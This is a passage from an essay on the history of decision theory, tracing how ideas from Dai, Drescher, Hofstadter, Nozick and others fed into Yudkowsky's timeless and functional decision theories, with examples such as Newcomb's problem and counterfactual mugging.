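In that example, agent T values time and agent S values space. Either might run in a place rich in the resource it has little use for. Suppose a place is worth 10 to the agent that values its main resource and 1 to the other, and each agent is equally likely to land in either kind of place. If both keep whatever they find, each averages 5.5. If each hands the place over whenever it suits the other better, each averages 10. Each agent is the program that does best on average across all the places where it might run, and the two don't bargain.

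Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, contains this way of choosing. An agent following Dai's theory has a list of programs it cares about, finds every point at which they call its own decision procedure, and chooses the output that makes the programs run the way it prefers. Dai wrote the post because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish his theory soon. He described it as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own. The post doesn't name Hofstadter or Drescher.

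This is much like the procedure Dai described in 2006, with programs in place of mathematical structures. He later called the 2006 post an early form of the theory, so this is the best-documented line of descent from any text before 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* goes back further, to a January 1999 post to the everything-list in which Dai first described an approach later known as UDASSA. The timeline's compiler, Issa Rice, says only that UDASSA "seems to be a precursor".

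Finney's place in this history is less certain. He was arguing with Dai in 2002, so Dai knew his argument, and it may have helped persuade Dai to consider all his copies at once, as Dai did in 2006. But when Dai said that Finney had come close to some of the ideas behind timeless decision theory, he was describing a resemblance to Yudkowsky's theory that he had noticed later.

One of Dai's examples, counterfactual mugging, also resembles an argument in Drescher's book. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem on LessWrong in March 2009. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, you get $10,000, but only if the predictor thinks you would have paid after heads. If you start with $100, being someone who pays leaves you with $5,050 on average, and being someone who refuses leaves you with $100. Drescher made the same kind of argument in 2006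 for leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box. Nesov may have read this or may have thought of his problem independently, and neither Dai's post nor the timeline shows which.

### Drescher and Yudkowsky

Drescher proposed his metacircular theory on 20 August 2009, in a comment on Yudkowsky's outline. He gave it up in favour of Yudkowsky's theory almost as soon as Yudkowsky replied.

In the comments on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher also restated Yudkowsky's theory in his own terms. Causal theorists hold that what would be the case if you acted depends on what your act causes. In Drescher's restatement, it depends on everything caused by the computation behind your act, wherever that computation runs. He thought the two versions were the same theory, but his starts from a person's act, which he considered closer to how people think. His version was also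 a candidate for the theory of "would be if" that his book had lacked.

At the Singularity Summit that October, he told the audience that Yudkowsky and others might be converging on "a much more rigorous and elegant underlying theory" than the one in his book. He stayed in contact with this group, and in April 2010 he sent their private mailing list a new puzzle about an agent that can simulate its own predictor.

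Yudkowsky clearly influenced Drescher in 2009. It is harder to tell whether *Good and Real* had influenced Yudkowsky before then. Yudkowsky's outline said that timeless decision theory had been the "hidden background" to an earlier blog post on moral responsibility, so he didn't get it from Drescher's metacircular proposal. But the book came out in 2006, and he could have encountered it first.

The 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory* doesn't show whether Yudkowsky built on Drescher's book. He cites Drescher in a footnote, as one of three examples of other decision theories in the literature, which shows only that he knew the book. The paper's last chapter sounds a good deal like Drescher. Yudkowsky argues that a decision can determine an outcome without changing it, and that the future is already written but "we are ourselves the writers". However, both men were answering the two-boxer's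 argument that you can't change what is in the box, and people who accept determinism don't have many ways to answer it.

### Yudkowsky's other sources

In the abstract of the same paper, Yudkowsky says that his theory formalizes Hofstadter's superrationality, so he knew the idea and wanted readers to make the connection. But the paper's reference list omits Hofstadter's columns and includes only one item connected with him, a story from an anthology he co-edited. Demski says that Yudkowsky "shared the same core intuition" as Hofstadter but tried to reclaim the word "rational" for it. That description fits whether Yudkowsky learned the intuition from Hofstadter or already had it.

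Yudkowsky draws most clearly on Nozick. In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they would follow dominance when a gene accounts for the correlation but not in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky quotes the challenge at length, calls it a very insightful agenda, and begins his own case by answering it. His example resembles the smoking case, with chewing gum in place of cigarettes. He argues that a causal decision theorist has a reason to resolve, before the prediction, to take one box, but nobody has a similar reason to resolve to avoid gum.

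Yudkowsky also used a variation of Newcomb's problem from Martin Gardner's 1974 column, in which you get the million only if a large number written in the box is prime. The predictor chooses a prime if it expects you to take one box. Gardner wanted to emphasize that nothing you do can alter the contents. Yudkowsky noticed that this made the prize depend on the result of an abstract calculation, which is what a decision is in his own theory.

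Another of Yudkowsky's sources, a 1985 essay by the philosopher Edward McClennen, is close to Gauthier's work. In McClennen's example, one player chooses whether to trust a second player, who then chooses whether to cooperate. If the first trusts and the second cooperates, the first gets 4 and the second gets 3. But the second player would get 4 by exploiting that trust, leaving the first with 1. The first player therefore takes precautions, and each gets 2. The second player would do better if able to commit to cooperating.

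McClennen's essay appeared in *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, which Yudkowsky recommended in his 2009 outline as a standard source on problems like Newcomb's. The anthology also contains Lewis's paper on the prisoners, Davis's defence of the symmetry argument, and Gauthier's essay on constrained maximization. None of these three is in Yudkowsky's reference list, but anyone who followed his advice would have come across them. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that he hadn't read a work.

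### Is "subjunctive dependence" Drescher's idea?

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it. The term sounds like Drescher's subjunctive means-end relation, and the two ideas cover many of the same cases. For example, a predictor that simulates you computes the same function you do, so both accounts give you a reason to take one box.

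But Drescher's relation connects an act with a goal, while subjunctive dependence connects physical systems with a function. The raised hand also seems to be a case of Drescher's relation but not of subjunctive dependence. The universe was not computing Drescher's decision a billion years ago, so no shared function links his hand to the state of the universe then.

The 2017 idea is closer to Drescher's 2009 restatement of timeless decision theory, which also accounts for every place where a computation runs. Yudkowsky may have remembered that exchange when he and Soares chose the word "subjunctive". But it is the ordinary grammatical term for statements about what would be the case, and philosophers used it that way long before Drescher.

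### Works that seem to have played little part

Later decision theorists do give Gauthier some credit. A passage quoted in the timeline, apparently about Dai's theory, says that the idea "follows in the wake of" Gauthier's 1994 work, which recommended choosing overall policies. That work is later than *Morals by Agreement*, and the passage doesn't say that Dai had read Gauthier. It also mentions a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham in 2010, so it seems to list related ideas rather than sources.

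Spohn seems to have had even less influence. His theory of dependency equilibria was in print by 2007, but Yudkowsky's 2010 paper doesn't cite it. Rice's list of things still missing from the timeline includes the symmetry argument and "Something about Spohn".

Yudkowsky's paper doesn't cite the work on program equilibrium either, but some ideas in the 2009 discussions resembled it. One participant in the discussion of his outline suggested a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which each program could read its opponent's source code and had 100 million steps to choose a move. Howard had described a very similar tournament in 1988. Another participant suggested that if A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B in effect moves first, which is how Howard's TAT-FOR-TAT works. Programmers could easily have thought of both ideas without reading Howard.

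Howard cited Hofstadter's June 1983 column, so program equilibrium and acausal trade are both connected to superrationality, but they seem to have developed separately for more than twenty years. Oesterheld worked on both. In 2017 he explicitly used Hofstadter's superrationality and Drescher's chapter to argue for cooperation across a multiverse, and in 2018 he published *Robust program equilibrium*.
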